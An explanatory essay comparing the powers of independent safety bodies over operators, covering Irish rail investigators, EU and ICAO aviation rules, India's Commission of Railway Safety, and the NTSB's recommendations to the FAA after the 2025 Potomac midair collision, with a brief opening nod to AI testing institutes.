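# The authority of independent safety bodies over ministries and firms, from railways and nuclear plants to AI

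## What it means for safety advice to bind

In many dangerous industries, one body finds hazards and another decides what to do about them. A small government office may investigate why trains collide or aircraft crash, while the ministry or company that runs them has the money, staff and authority to make changes. The investigators propose a remedy to the operator. Whether the remedy happens depends on the operator, any regulator involved, and what the law requires in response to the proposal. Governments have begun to build a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence, in which public institutes test advanced models and the companies that train them decide on their release.

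On 9 January 2026, Ireland's Railway Accident Investigation Unit (RAIU, 2026) issued an urgent notice to the company that manages the rail network. The unit had not yet finished a wider investigation, but it judged that staff who go onto the live line needed more protection at once. The notice made interim recommendations meant to prompt immediate action, but the unit could not order the company to adopt them.

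An office like this is an advisory body, which may investigate, test and recommend but cannot order anyone to act. A regulator can, because the law lets it set requirements, withhold approval, issue orders or impose penalties. An operating ministry is a government department that runs the activity itself, such as a state railway or a weapons plant, and it often writes the safety rules as well. A recommendation is a formal, recorded proposal for a safety measure to a named recipient, who may refuse it. "Binding" can mean that the law requires the recipient to act on a recommendation, or only that it requires the recipient to answer.

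### Four levels of authority

Public safety bodies hold authority of four kinds, running roughly from weak to strong:

1. Publishing findings. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the air accident rules of the United Nations' civil aviation agency, investigators should publish the established facts of a prominent crash within thirty days, and nobody has to reply.
2. Recommending, with a duty to respond. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch made 32 recommendations after the Shoreham Airshow accident of 2015, according to the AAIB's *What is a Safety Recommendation?* (2018), and each recipient owed it an answer.
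3. Prior approval. A Japanese electricity company may not restart a reactor until the nuclear regulator consents, a power that Japan created after years of relying on an advisory commission.
4. Orders and penalties. Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation, the CRR, required companies to take action in 65 instances in 2021.

These levels differ in what happens when the recipient refuses. A recipient need not respond to a published finding, but it must write a letter to refuse a recommendation. Under prior approval, the activity cannot start until the safety body is satisfied, and the delay hurts the operator. Fines or prosecution back up orders, but the regulator has to act first, and the activity usually continues while it gathers evidence. The ranking of the top two levels is therefore only approximate, since a timid regulator with the power to give orders may achieve less than a modest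 one whose approval the operator needs.

Two bodies can oversee the same railway with different powers. In the year of those 65 required actions, the CRR also received seven reports from the RAIU containing 36 recommendations. Companies had to make any correction the CRR demanded, and the CRR monitored each one until it was closed, but a company could decline to follow an RAIU recommendation it thought mistaken.

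### Access and independence

A power of access is a legal right to enter sites, obtain documents or test systems without the operator's consent. It concerns what a safety body can learn, so it is separate from the four levels of authority, which describe what follows from the body's findings.

A safety body can have strong powers to gather evidence but no power to stop an activity, as air accident investigators in the European Union do. Under *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), the investigator in charge has immediate and unrestricted access to the crash site and the wreckage, controls the flight recorders, and can require witnesses to produce evidence. The investigator can also see relevant records held by the airline, the manufacturer and the aviation authorities, even if confidentiality rules would otherwise prevent it. Member states must set penalties for breaches of the regulation,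 and its preamble lists obstruction of investigators among the acts to punish. But the regulation does not let the investigator ground aircraft. A government could also do the reverse, giving a body a veto over an activity but leaving it to judge from whatever papers the operator chooses to supply.

Independence is a separate matter. It means that a body's appointments, budget, staff and publications are protected from those it reviews, and it can be tested by asking who appoints, who pays and who can dismiss. Irish law is mixed on this point. Under *S.I. No. 430/2020* (2020), the regulations that now govern rail accident investigation, the RAIU must be independent of the railway companies and functionally independent of the regulator. But the transport minister appoints the investigators, chooses the chief investigator and sets their pay, with the consent of the minister for public expenditure.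 The regulation that covers these points sets no terms for dismissal.

Until 2014 the investigators worked inside the rail regulator, then called the Railway Safety Commission. In its annual report for that year, the commission described moving the investigation function and its staff to the transport department to comply with European requirements. The move separated the investigators from the regulator but placed them in the minister's department.

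None of this changed what a recommendation from the unit could do. ICAO's trainers treat it as a separate question whether investigators are independent and what happens to their recommendations. In ICAO's *Monitor the progress of received safety recommendations*, a training exercise, students draft a procedure for answering recommendations in "Coronaland", a fictional state whose accident investigators belong to its civil aviation authority. Coronaland can have a good system of replies even though its investigators are not independent.

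### Why accident investigators rarely give orders

Governments have mostly decided not to let accident investigators give orders, even when the investigators have full access and secure independence. In European aviation, the law sets this limit. A national investigation authority may take on extra work in collecting and analysing safety information only if the work brings "no responsibility in regulatory, administrative or standards matters".

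One reason is that the regulator's own decisions often bear on the accident. It may have approved the design, missed something when it inspected the operator, or written a rule that made matters worse. An investigator who also did the regulator's job would find such failings awkward to report. The Irish regulations therefore allow the RAIU to investigate any decision, action or omission of the rail regulator that bears on an accident, and require the regulator to cooperate. If the unit gave orders itself, it would sooner or later have to judge whether one of them had helped cause an accident, for example by requiring a new type of coupling that then failed.

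The other standard reason concerns witnesses. Annex 13 requires states to keep investigations separate from proceedings over blame or liability. It also bars the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than investigation, unless a competent authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. According to the accompanying note, people may stop speaking openly to investigators if such material is used for purposes unconnected with safety. The European regulation has a similar protection and exception for the courts.

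This argument is a sound reason to keep punishment away from investigators, but it supports less than people sometimes assume. A body could order an airline to replace a part without punishing the mechanic who fitted it, and it is not obvious that the mechanic would then keep quiet. The note also gives no data to support its prediction about behaviour.

In a 2008 paper to ICAO, European states observed that corrective action sometimes needs significant resources, and that the recipient may fear it will turn out, years later, to have done very little good. Somebody has to weigh that cost against other uses of the money, and investigators are not well placed to do it, because they study one accident closely and do not pay for the remedy.

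The objection to non-binding advice is that its recipients may ignore it for decades, since refusing takes only a letter, which can be much the same each time. The European states partly conceded this in 2008, when they called a recommendation "not enforceable per se" and dependent on strong evidence and persuasive analysis. An operating ministry that also writes the safety rules and would have to find the money may not be open to persuasion.

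The objection is strongest where there is no separate regulator. The reasons for denying investigators the power to give orders support giving that power to another body. If a separate regulator exists, it makes sense for the investigator to remain free to criticise and for the regulator to decide what to compel. Where the ministry is both operator and rule-maker, denying the investigator that power still protects its candour, but it leaves the decision about the hazard to the one party with a motive to tolerate it.

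As a partial remedy, the 2008 paper advised addressing recommendations to regulators even when someone else must carry them out. Irish rail law now takes a similar approach. A company that receives a recommendation must report to the regulator at least every quarter on the measures it has taken or planned, and the regulator must ensure that the recommendation gets due consideration and, "where appropriate", action. The regulator can take enforcement action if an investigation finds that the company failed in its existing legal duties, but not solely because the company refused a recommendation.

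### The duty to respond in law

A duty to respond is a legal obligation to answer a recommendation by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal. Such duties exist in several fields, including at American nuclear weapons plants, and some bind the recipient much more strictly than others.

Section 63 of Ireland's *Railway Safety Act 2005*, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, imposed an early and loose duty to respond to safety recommendations. Anyone who received a recommendation from the investigation unit had to supply a statement "as soon as practicable after receiving it", setting out the action taken or under consideration, or the reasons for taking none. The duty covered railway companies, as well as government ministers, local authorities and any other public body that, in the unit's opinion, had or might have a function in the matter. The unit could therefore demand an explanation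 from a minister, but the section set no date by which the minister had to give it.

*S.I. No. 258/2014* (2014) repealed section 63 on 1 July 2014, according to the Law Reform Commission's revised text of the Act. Those regulations, and the 2020 regulations that followed, introduced scheduled reporting instead. Companies report quarterly to the regulator, while the regulator and other public bodies that receive recommendations report to the unit at least yearly. Reports are now regular, but the paragraphs that require them mention only measures taken or planned and no longer mention reasons for doing nothing. Companies also now report to the regulator, whereas section 63 had them report to the investigators who made the recommendation.

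Article 18 of the EU's aviation regulation is stricter. The recipient must acknowledge the letter and, within 90 days of receiving it, tell the investigators what actions it has taken or is considering and, where appropriate, how long they will take to complete. If it takes no action, it must explain why. The investigators then have 60 days to tell the recipient whether they find the reply adequate, and they must give reasons if they disagree with a decision to take no action.

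Britain uses the same two periods. The AAIB grades each reply as adequate, partially adequate or not adequate. It notes that the grade applies only to the reply, so an adequate grade does not mean that the work is finished. If the recipient plans no action, the AAIB grades the reply not adequate and closes the recommendation.

The international rule binds states. Under paragraph 6.10 of Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, a state that receives a recommendation must tell the proposing state within ninety days what preventive action it has taken or is considering, or why it will take none. The ninety days run from the date of the letter, whereas the European period runs from its receipt. ICAO's member states had accepted some rule on recommendations since the 1970s, but a 2010 amendment added the time frame and the provisions on recording replies and monitoring progress.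 A state can depart from the standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference. According to a working paper for ICAO's Assembly, the annex calls only for a reply, a record of it and some monitoring.

Each of these texts legally requires recipients to answer safety advice but not to act on it. A small Hungarian case gives some idea of how recipients use this freedom. Carriages on the forest railway at Lillafüred derailed three times in June and July 2020, shortly after a reconstruction. The Transportation Safety Bureau's non-binding *Final Report* gave recipients the usual 90 days to report what they had done or planned to do, or to justify not accepting the advice.

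The bureau had already asked the railway company to develop coupling standards with similar railways. The company went back to its older, thinner coupling pins as a stopgap, had a new coupling element designed, and defended its own practices against those of other narrow-gauge lines. The bureau says no couplings have tangled since. It had also asked the company to put one person in charge of technical decisions in its reconstruction projects. The company replied that the carriage work was nearly over and there was "no time and possibility" for a change on that scale, though it did have outside inspectors supervising the track works. Both replies appear to satisfy the duty, even though the coupling repair was temporary and the answer about the carriages was an excuse.

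The duty to reply reliably produces a record, but the record's value depends on who can read it. The EU keeps recommendations and replies in a central database. The 2012 rules on the *Status of responses to safety recommendations* limited access to the replies to bodies that themselves received recommendations. Investigators outside the EU could request access, and the European Commission judged each request. A July 2019 decision opened the replies to the general public, according to aviationreporting.eu, so journalists and bereaved families can now check whether a recommendation was refused before a later accident. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, also publishes its own replies every year. The most recent review among these sources, the *2024 Annual Safety Recommendations Review* (2024), covers the recommendations EASA received in 2023.

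Even the duty to answer is weakly enforced. A recipient who refuses within ninety days and gives reasons has complied in full. If no reply arrives in that time, ICAO advises in its training material that it would be "prudent" to formally request a status report. EU member states must set penalties that could in principle apply to a recipient who never replies, but the examples in the regulation's preamble are leaking protected information, obstructing investigators and failing to report an accident.

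## India: the Commission of Railway Safety and the Ministry of Railways

India's railways are a department of the central government. The Railway Board, which heads the Ministry of Railways, makes policy, runs operations and regulates them, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Legislative Brief Railways (Amendment) Bill 2024*. The safety inspectors belong to the Commission of Railway Safety, a small office in the Ministry of Civil Aviation. New passenger lines need the Commission's approval before they open, but after a crash it can only make recommendations, which the railways may reject.

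### Why the inspectors left the Railway Board

Private companies built and ran the first Indian railways, and the colonial government appointed consulting engineers to control them. When the state began to build lines itself, these engineers became Government Inspectors, whose position the law recognised in 1883. They worked under the Railway Board, so the authority that ran the trains also supervised their inspectors.

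That arrangement ended after a railway disaster at Bihta, in Bihar. According to the Commission of Railway Safety's *Annual Report for 2024-2025*, the government responded by setting up the Pacific Locomotive Committee, which in 1939 recommended separating the inspectorate from the Board. The committee relied on a principle in the Government of India Act 1935 that railway inspectors should be independent of the authority administering the railways. Both houses of the legislature agreed, and the government made the change in May 1941.

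The inspectors moved first to the communications department and later to Civil Aviation. The 1939 principle required only that they be placed outside the railways, so any ministry that did not run trains would have met it.

The separation is incomplete. The central government appoints Commissioners from among railway officers, but they never return to the railways, so they need not worry about a future post there. Their deputies come on loan from the railways and do return. Under section 7 of *The Railways Act, 1989* (India Code, 1989), a Commissioner may enter any railway, summon its staff and demand its documents, but only "subject to the control of the Central Government".

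### Approving new lines

No railway may carry passengers until the central government has sanctioned its opening (section 21, LawGist, *The Railways Act*). The government must first obtain a Commissioner's report on whether the line is fit. After considering the report, it may sanction the opening, with safety conditions if it thinks them necessary (Indian Kanoon, *Section 22(3) in The Railways Act, 1989*). On its face, the Act therefore gives the Commissioner an advisory role in the government's decision.

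The government has delegated its power to open new lines to the Commissioner, who therefore decides in practice. The railway sends the Commissioner its documents a month before the proposed opening. The Commissioner checks them, inspects the line with railway officers, and either authorises it or lists what is wrong. If the line fails, the Commissioner can insist on a second inspection or let the government open it once the railway has corrected the faults. In 2024–25 the Commissioners authorised about 577 km of new line, 1,554 km of additional track and 132 km converted to a different gauge. They also sanctioned 1,039 smaller works, such as remodelled yards and altered signalling.

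The Commission has less authority over new trains. The Chief Commissioner examines each proposed locomotive or coach and may recommend conditions, but the Ministry of Railways approves it. Since 2023, the head of the railways' own research and standards organisation has approved designs classed as "derived" rather than new.

The government can also take back what it has delegated. In May 2022 it exempted footbridges, road bridges, minor bridges and electrification, among other works, from needing the Commissioner's sanction. In May 2023 it exempted several kinds of signalling, including most new automatic block signalling, in which passing trains operate the signals.

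The Commission of Railway Safety has asked the Railway Board for much of this back. It argues that an authority under pressure to finish a project should not certify its own work, and it points to two major accidents on newly commissioned automatic signalling, where inquiries found that staff had seriously misunderstood the operating rules. This is reasonable evidence for an outside check, although an inspector who examines equipment before it enters service might not discover that station staff are confused about the paperwork. The Commission has also asked to approve Kavach, the Indian system that brakes a train automatically when its driver passes a red signal.

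### From inquiry to reply

Section 114 of the Act requires a Commissioner to hold an inquiry when an accident to a passenger train kills someone, permanently disables a passenger or seriously damages railway property. The rules set the threshold for serious damage at 20 million rupees. A Commissioner may also investigate other accidents. The Commissioner advertises the inquiry in newspapers so that the public can give evidence, then inspects the site and hears witnesses. If the government appoints a separate commission of inquiry, the Commissioner must stop their own inquiry.

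The final report goes to the Railway Board, although the Chief Commissioner checks a new Commissioner's first three reports before they are sent. The Ministry of Railways described what happens next in *CRS Report on Train Accidents* (2003), a written answer to Parliament. The zonal railways, the regional administrations that run the trains, examine the recommendations with the ministry, which then tells the Commission in an "action-taken report" which ones it accepts. The operator therefore makes the final decision on accident recommendations.

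The Act's chapter on accidents has sections on notices, inquiries, witness statements and returns, but no section heading mentions a reply. The Ministry of Railways told Parliament in its *Commission on Railway Safety* (2011) that a time frame for follow-up exists, but this has not led to prompt answers.

A derailment at Korai, in the eastern state of Odisha, illustrates what the replies contain. The inquiry into it is one of fourteen whose abstracts the Commission of Railway Safety (2026) has published. In November 2022 the wire holding up a goods wagon's door broke. The door swung loose, hit the end of a platform, snapped off and jammed under a wheel. Fourteen wagons derailed, and some landed on the platforms. The Commissioner blamed a "systemic failure" in how the railways ran these wagons and made nine recommendations.

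The railways acted fully on one of the recommendations, building ramps at the ends of high platforms at 33 stations, which their own manual already required. The research organisation wrote a specification for couplings that stop wagons from climbing over one another, but the railways cancelled the tender for the wagons concerned, and the engineers started again on a new design. The Commissioner had also asked the railways to withdraw a local rule, saying it circumvented the Railway Board's instructions, but the ministry replied that the rule conformed to them.

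In one recommendation, the Commissioner asked the railways to examine a lower speed limit for these wagons, given "the havoc caused by their derailment at high speeds". The ministry refused outright, because the train had been travelling at 68 km/h, within its limit, and speeding had not caused the accident. That is true, but the recommendation concerned how much damage a derailment does, which the ministry did not address.

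### How many recommendations the railways accept

In 2024–25 the Commission of Railway Safety received two action-taken reports covering 15 recommendations, of which the Railway Board had accepted 13. At the end of March 2025 the ministry still owed replies on 119 recommendations from 12 inquiries, so it had answered only about one in nine. The ministry's explanation is that safe train operation requires deliberation at various levels.

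The tallies are similar for two expert committees that reviewed railway safety as a whole. The Khanna committee delivered the second part of its report in 2001, and the Ministry of Railways gave the outcome in *Rail Safety Report Gathering Dust* (2002). The Kakodkar committee, led by the nuclear scientist Anil Kakodkar, reported in 2012. Its figures appear in the *Fifteenth Report* (2017) of the Standing Committee on Railways, the parliamentary committee that oversees the ministry.

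| Source of recommendations | Accepted, wholly or partly | Not accepted | Undecided | Position at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's accident inquiries (replies received in 2024–25, and backlog) | 13 | 2 | 119 | March 2025 |
| Khanna committee, second part | 83 | 9 | 36 | November 2002 |
| Kakodkar committee | 87 | 19 | 0 | December 2016 |

Outright refusal is fairly rare in all three rows, but accepted recommendations may take years to carry out. Five years after the Kakodkar report, the ministry had implemented 27 of the report's 106 recommendations. It expected some of the others to take about five more years because they needed trials of new technology.

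Action on the Commission's own advice can be just as slow. After accidents in 2017, 2018 and 2019, it recommended that signals drivers could not see properly be mounted on gantries above the track. The Railway Board issued a policy and drawings in December 2023, and in August 2024 the Commission complained that progress was still too slow.

A disagreement over shunting has also persisted. The railways changed their general rules to let trains move on lines not physically isolated from a line where another train is arriving. If a driver passes a red signal, nothing stops the two trains from colliding. The Commissioner who investigated a collision at Singhpur in April 2023 asked for a review, and counted 120 cases of trains passing red signals in a little over three years. The ministry replied that it had already reviewed the matter. The Railway Board has since appointed a committee to examine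 it, and the Commission of Railway Safety is asking the Board to speed up the committee's work.

Some exchanges end in a partial concession. In February 2025 the Commission objected that the railways had begun running the vehicles that measure track condition every four months instead of every three on lines with speeds of 110 to 130 km/h. The Railway Board kept the longer interval and cited practice abroad. Three months later it doubled the frequency of a different track measurement, to once a month.

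### Confidential reports and Parliament's proposal

In its 2002 answer, the ministry described the Commission's inquiry reports as confidential and barred anyone from citing them in court. The Chief Commissioner could recommend publishing a report, but the Ministry of Civil Aviation made the final decision. The air accident rules protect witness statements and recordings, whereas the Indian practice covered the whole report, including the advice to the railways.

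This much secrecy makes it easier for the railways to reject a measure, because passengers and journalists cannot ask for the reasons if they do not know that anyone proposed it. The Commission's website does list selected proposals in *Key Safety Recommendations of Accident Enquiries*, but without the railways' replies. The 2026 abstracts include the replies, but they appeared three and a half years after the Korai derailment.

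Members of Parliament have also had trouble finding out. In 2011 two of them asked whether the railways had failed to implement recommendations of "Railway Safety Commissions". The ministry took this to mean special commissions of inquiry and replied that the question did not arise because it had appointed none in three years. In July 2025 another member asked for the outcome of each inquiry completed in the past five years. The Ministry of Railways' *Investigations by Commission of Railway Safety* (2025) gave no outcome for any accident and said only that the railways take "appropriate action".

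Parliament's transport committee had proposed a modest remedy years earlier. Under its proposal, the railways could not reject or overrule any of the Commission's recommendations until the Chairman of the Railway Board had met the Chief Commissioner. The Commission would also report to the committee every six months on the status of its recommendations and on any such meetings. The ministry would still have made the decision, but its most senior official would have had to defend a refusal in person, and Parliament would have been told about it.

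The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Railway Safety* (2010), the government's answer, listed these proposals without accepting or rejecting them, and described the Commission's functions as "inspectorial, investigatory and advisory". The Commission now holds coordination meetings with the Railway Board, where it regularly follows up on overdue replies, but its published account of its procedures does not require a meeting before a refusal.

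### Balasore, June 2023

On 2 June 2023 the Coromandel Express approached Bahanaga Bazar station, near Balasore in Odisha, with a green signal to run straight through. The points sent it onto a side line, where it hit a standing goods train. It also collided with another express. The crash killed at least 293 people and injured more than 900, according to Scroll's *Faulty signalling, botched repairs led to Odisha train accident*.

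The Commissioner traced the false signal to two pieces of faulty work on the signalling circuits. Staff had done the first in 2018 and the second hours before the crash, while replacing an electric barrier at a level crossing. Business Standard's *'Lapses at multiple levels'* adds that wrongly labelled wires in a trackside box had led to a mix-up during maintenance.

According to Sambad English, incorrect wiring had caused an earlier incident, and the Commissioner concluded that the railways would have avoided the Balasore crash if they had corrected the problem then. The points at Bahanaga Bazar had also behaved oddly more than once. Frontline reported the Commissioner's finding that the signalling staff could have traced the fault if the station master had told them about this.

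These warnings came from faults that railway staff had seen, not from recommendations that the ministry had refused. A power to give orders would have helped only if the Commission had known about the faults. Committees of railway officers investigate the less serious train accidents and send their reports to the Commissioner for review, so the Commission depends on the operator to notice and report what went wrong. Balasore is therefore better evidence for stronger reporting to the Commission than for making its recommendations binding.

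Among other things, the Commissioner recommended a campaign to update the wiring diagrams so that staff altering a circuit could rely on them. The Commissioner sent the report to the Ministry of Railways about a month after the crash, and newspapers were quoting it within days. It was much harder to find out what the railways did in response. Balasore was one of eight serious accidents in 2023–24, and at the end of March 2025 the Commission was still waiting for action-taken reports on six of that year's inquiries. Its table doesn't name the accidents, so it doesn't show whether Balasore was among the six. The ministry's "appropriate action" answer of July 2025 was a general one that included Balasore.

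The ministry can be more forthcoming. After a goods train hit the Kanchanjunga Express in June 2024, the ministry gave Parliament a list of steps taken on the Commission's recommendations, in the Rajya Sabha's *CRS Report on Collission of Kanchenjunga Express with Goods Train* (2024). Within two months of the crash, which happened on a line with automatic signals, it had also issued a single set of local rules for automatic signalling.

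### The safety authority that India did not create

The Kakodkar committee objected that the Railway Board was "rule maker, operator and regulator, all wrapped in one" (quoted in Bhattacharjee, 2016, *Railways safety standards*). It proposed a statutory Railway Safety Authority, independent of the Board and with its own secretariat and budget, to regulate safety, investigate accidents and oversee safety management.

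Dinesh Trivedi, the railway minister who had appointed the committee, backed the authority in his 2012 budget speech. The Ministry of Railways' *Rail Safety* (2014) described the committee's recommendations as still under examination, and by late 2016 Bhattacharjee reported that the railways had shelved the authority. As of 19 June 2026, the Railways Act had a chapter on an authority to develop railway land but none on a safety authority.

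The design had weaknesses. The Ministry of Railways would have paid for the body that regulated it. The authority would also have investigated accidents on a network it regulated, a conflict of roles that Ireland ended in 2014. India already has a similar conflict, since a Commissioner can approve a line and later investigate a crash on it. But the proposal would at least have given someone other than the operator the power to insist on a safety measure, and shelving it left that power with the operator alone.

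### The ministry's case

The ministry stated its view most directly when the Standing Committee on Railways asked for a much smaller change, a Railway Board member responsible only for safety. The ministry replied that safety is integral to building, certifying, operating and maintaining a railway. Each Board member already answered for safety in one area, such as track or signalling, and the member for traffic coordinated their safety work. The committee called this reply "very dismissive" and repeated its request.

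The ministry has a stronger case than that exchange suggests. It has to pay for every measure and fit it into a crowded timetable, and it has told Parliament that even accepted recommendations depend on money and successful trials. Some of the Commission's recommendations would also be unsuitable as binding orders. Recent inquiries have recommended that the railways station relief trains where they can reach the relevant section of line within five minutes, and that they "reinvent" the device that checks whether a driver is alert. An engineer would reasonably want to discuss these proposals before committing to them.

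The safety record also supports the ministry's case. Train accidents fell from 110 in 2015–16 to 31 in 2024–25, and the Commission itself credits track renewal, modern coaches and better signalling. But the number of serious accidents the Commission investigated rose from two in 2020–21 to eight in each of the last two years on record, and 331 people died in train accidents in 2023–24.

None of this justifies leaving 119 recommendations unanswered. Cost and the need for trials are good reasons to refuse a measure or adopt it in stages, and the ministry could state them in a reply. The ministry's strongest arguments are for keeping the power to decide, and they do not justify the lack of a deadline.

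Recent legislation has not changed who makes the decision. An amendment in force since 20 August 2025 moved the legal basis of the Railway Board from a 1905 law into the Railways Act. Like the older law, it allows the central government to give the Board any of the government's own powers under the Act. As worded, this could include the power to sanction new lines, which the government now delegates to the Commissioners.

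## United States: the National Transportation Safety Board and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American airlines, aircraft makers and pilots, and also runs the country's air traffic control. In running air traffic control, it resembles India's Railway Board, since it operates a system and writes the rules for it. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and can criticise the FAA in either role. The NTSB can only recommend measures, but the law requires a written answer within 90 days, and the NTSB can repeat a recommendation for as long as it likes.

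### The Board's powers and the duty to reply

Congress set up the Board in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and made it a separate agency in 1975. The President nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may come from one party. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the Board must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines.

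The National Transportation Safety Board has strong powers to gather evidence. Its investigators may enter accident sites and inspect records, and it can subpoena witnesses and documents and go to court to enforce its subpoenas. It also publishes much of what it collects. But it cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or change a rule, for the same reasons that accident investigators elsewhere cannot.

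When the Board sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, section 1135 of title 49 of the United States Code requires the Secretary to reply formally within 90 days. The reply must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a proposed timetable for whatever it accepts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The Board must make both the recommendation and the reply public. Another provision, reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 1117*, requires the Board to tell Congress each year how recipients responded to each recommendation.

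Section 1135 covers only the Department of Transportation, so an airline, a manufacturer or the Army can leave a recommendation unanswered without breaching the section. The Board still asks them to respond. In letters about the 2025 midair collision near Washington, the NTSB (2026) told both the FAA and the Army that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days".

### Grading the replies

The Board grades each reply and decides whether to close the recommendation. Under the 2008 version of the NTSB's *status definitions*, an open recommendation has an "acceptable response" if the recipient plans an action that would comply with it once completed. It has an "acceptable alternate response" if the recipient proposes a different action that would meet the same objective. If the recipient disagrees, the Board can record an "unacceptable response" and keep the recommendation open. British air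 accident investigators close a recommendation once the recipient has refused it, but the Board can continue the argument for years.

The NTSB reports that recipients accept about four in five of its recommendations. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives rates of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, and the rate stayed below 83% in every year between. In 2019 the NTSB put the average acceptance rate at more than 80% for over 14,900 recommendations. Its *Safety Recommendations* page lists 67 recommendations that it closed as acceptable in 2025 and nine that it closed as unacceptable.

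The NTSB's success rate moved by only two points in twenty years, so it appears to be a running total since 1967, which one bad year would barely change. It is therefore a poor guide to whether the FAA has recently become more or less cooperative. It also doesn't measure delay. When the NTSB had issued about 12,100 recommendations, it reported a success rate of almost 82% and 989 recommendations still open, which it said was the smallest backlog since 1975.

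The Board can also give partial action a good grade if it thinks the alternative meets its objective. The rate also counts cheap and expensive measures equally. After the Washington collision, the Board asked the FAA to require control towers to log the times when one controller covers two positions, and to require airlines to retrofit existing aircraft with a newer collision-avoidance system. If the FAA did the first and refused the second, it would score 50%, although the measure it refused would probably prevent more collisions.

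### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, collided over the Potomac River about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The FAA had laid out Route 4, which let helicopters fly directly beneath airliners on approach. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the route left only 75 feet of vertical clearance between the helicopter's path and the jet's.

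People who worked in this airspace had already seen the danger. An airliner had once come within 200 feet of a helicopter and abandoned its landing, which led to a working group on helicopters at the airport's control tower. The group recommended moving or removing Route 4, but the FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. In May 2023, staff at the regional approach control centre proposed letting fewer aircraft land per hour, but the proposal never reached the managers who could have approved it. The FAA also could not produce evidence that it had done the yearly reviews of helicopter charts its own order required.

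The working group's proposal was not a recommendation from the Board, so section 1135 gave the group no right to a written answer. As at Balasore, the warning came from inside the organisation that ran the system, so a stricter duty to answer the Board would not have helped.

In March 2025, before completing its final report, the Board issued urgent recommendations to close Route 4 between Hains Point and the Woodrow Wilson Bridge, and to restrict traffic when aircraft were using runways 15 and 33. The FAA closed that stretch of the route within days. In January 2026 it published an interim rule restricting use of the two runways while helicopters are operating in the area.

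It helped that the FAA draws the helicopter routes itself and needs no new equipment to close one. Both were also true when the working group made its proposal, but the Board made its request publicly and after 67 people had died.

The Board held its final meeting on the accident on 27 January 2026 and approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). It addressed 33 of the recommendations to the FAA, eight to the Army, and the other nine to the Department of Transportation, a Pentagon policy board and RTCA, which drafts technical standards for aviation. The Board's account of the probable cause included the placement of the route, the FAA's failure to assess the route's risk, an overloaded control tower and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about altimeter errors. The Board listed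 the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations on collision avoidance as a contributing factor.

### The FAA's first formal response

The Board published the FAA's replies on 18 May 2026, the last day of the 90-day period. An FAA spokesperson told The Air Current that the agency had fully addressed seven of the recommendations and planned to do the same for more than half of them by the end of 2027. The FAA promised further updates by 31 May 2027.

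| What the Board recommended | What the FAA replied in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require cockpit equipment that displays nearby traffic (ADS-B In) | Will start writing a rule, though Congress could dictate the timing or approach |
| Require the newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS X | Will update technical standards first, with no commitment yet to require it |
| Reassess how many aircraft may land per hour at the airport | Evaluating, with any change to follow an analysis in 2027 |
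| Set objective criteria for grading control towers, which affects controllers' pay | Will rely on existing collective bargaining and do another analysis in 2027 |
| Ensure that yearly reviews of helicopter charts take place | Completed an audit in November 2025 and expects an updated order by December 2026 |
| Train controllers in the limits of letting pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight | Will "review and enhance" the training |

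The Air Current called many of the FAA's replies vague, which is fair for several of them. But some of the Board's recommendations asked only for a study, such as reassessing the landing rate or evaluating whether helicopters and airliners should share a radio frequency when one controller handles both. It was proper for the FAA to reply to these that it was evaluating the matter, although taking until 2027 to reassess the landing rate is slow.

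The FAA's reply on ADS-B In is harder to defend. The Board had asked the FAA to require the technology, and section 1135 calls for a proposed timetable when the department accepts a recommendation. The FAA instead made the timing depend on a bill that Congress had not passed. Section 1135 sets no penalty for an incomplete answer, so the Board can do little except grade the reply poorly and ask again.

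The Army also responded, although section 1135 did not require it to. It agreed with seven of the eight recommendations addressed to it, or at least with their intent, but did not agree with the one on how to organise its safety staff.

The FAA has also made changes that a list of replies may not show. It has stopped controllers from relying on pilots' eyesight to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart in most controlled airspace, a practice that the Board said had contributed to the crash.

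These changes did not satisfy the Board. In July 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) said that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the gaps behind the accident. The FAA can say that it has addressed a recommendation, but the Board decides whether to close it. A machine-generated summary attached to *Congress' ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says* (Daleo, 2026) lists 47 of the 50 recommendations as still open in November. If that number is right, the Board had closed three, while the FAA had counted seven as done by May.

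### Why the FAA refused to require ADS-B In

The longest-running disagreement concerns Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, or ADS-B. ADS-B Out transmits an aircraft's position, height and speed, and ADS-B In can receive these transmissions from other aircraft and show the traffic to pilots. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since January 2020 but has never required ADS-B In.

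The Board has argued for ADS-B In since at least February 2008, when the FAA was writing the rule on ADS-B Out. At the January 2026 meeting, Homendy said the Board had recommended it 17 times since 2006. One of those recommendations came in 2021, after a 2019 collision between two sightseeing planes in Ketchikan, Alaska, when the Board asked the FAA to require both Out and In on commuter and charter aircraft. The FAA replied that such systems improve safety but it preferred voluntary adoption, because a new rule could "take several years". The Board objected in 2022. Almost a year and a half later, the FAA answered that its existing requirements "adequately address the needs of aviation safety", and repeated this in 2024.

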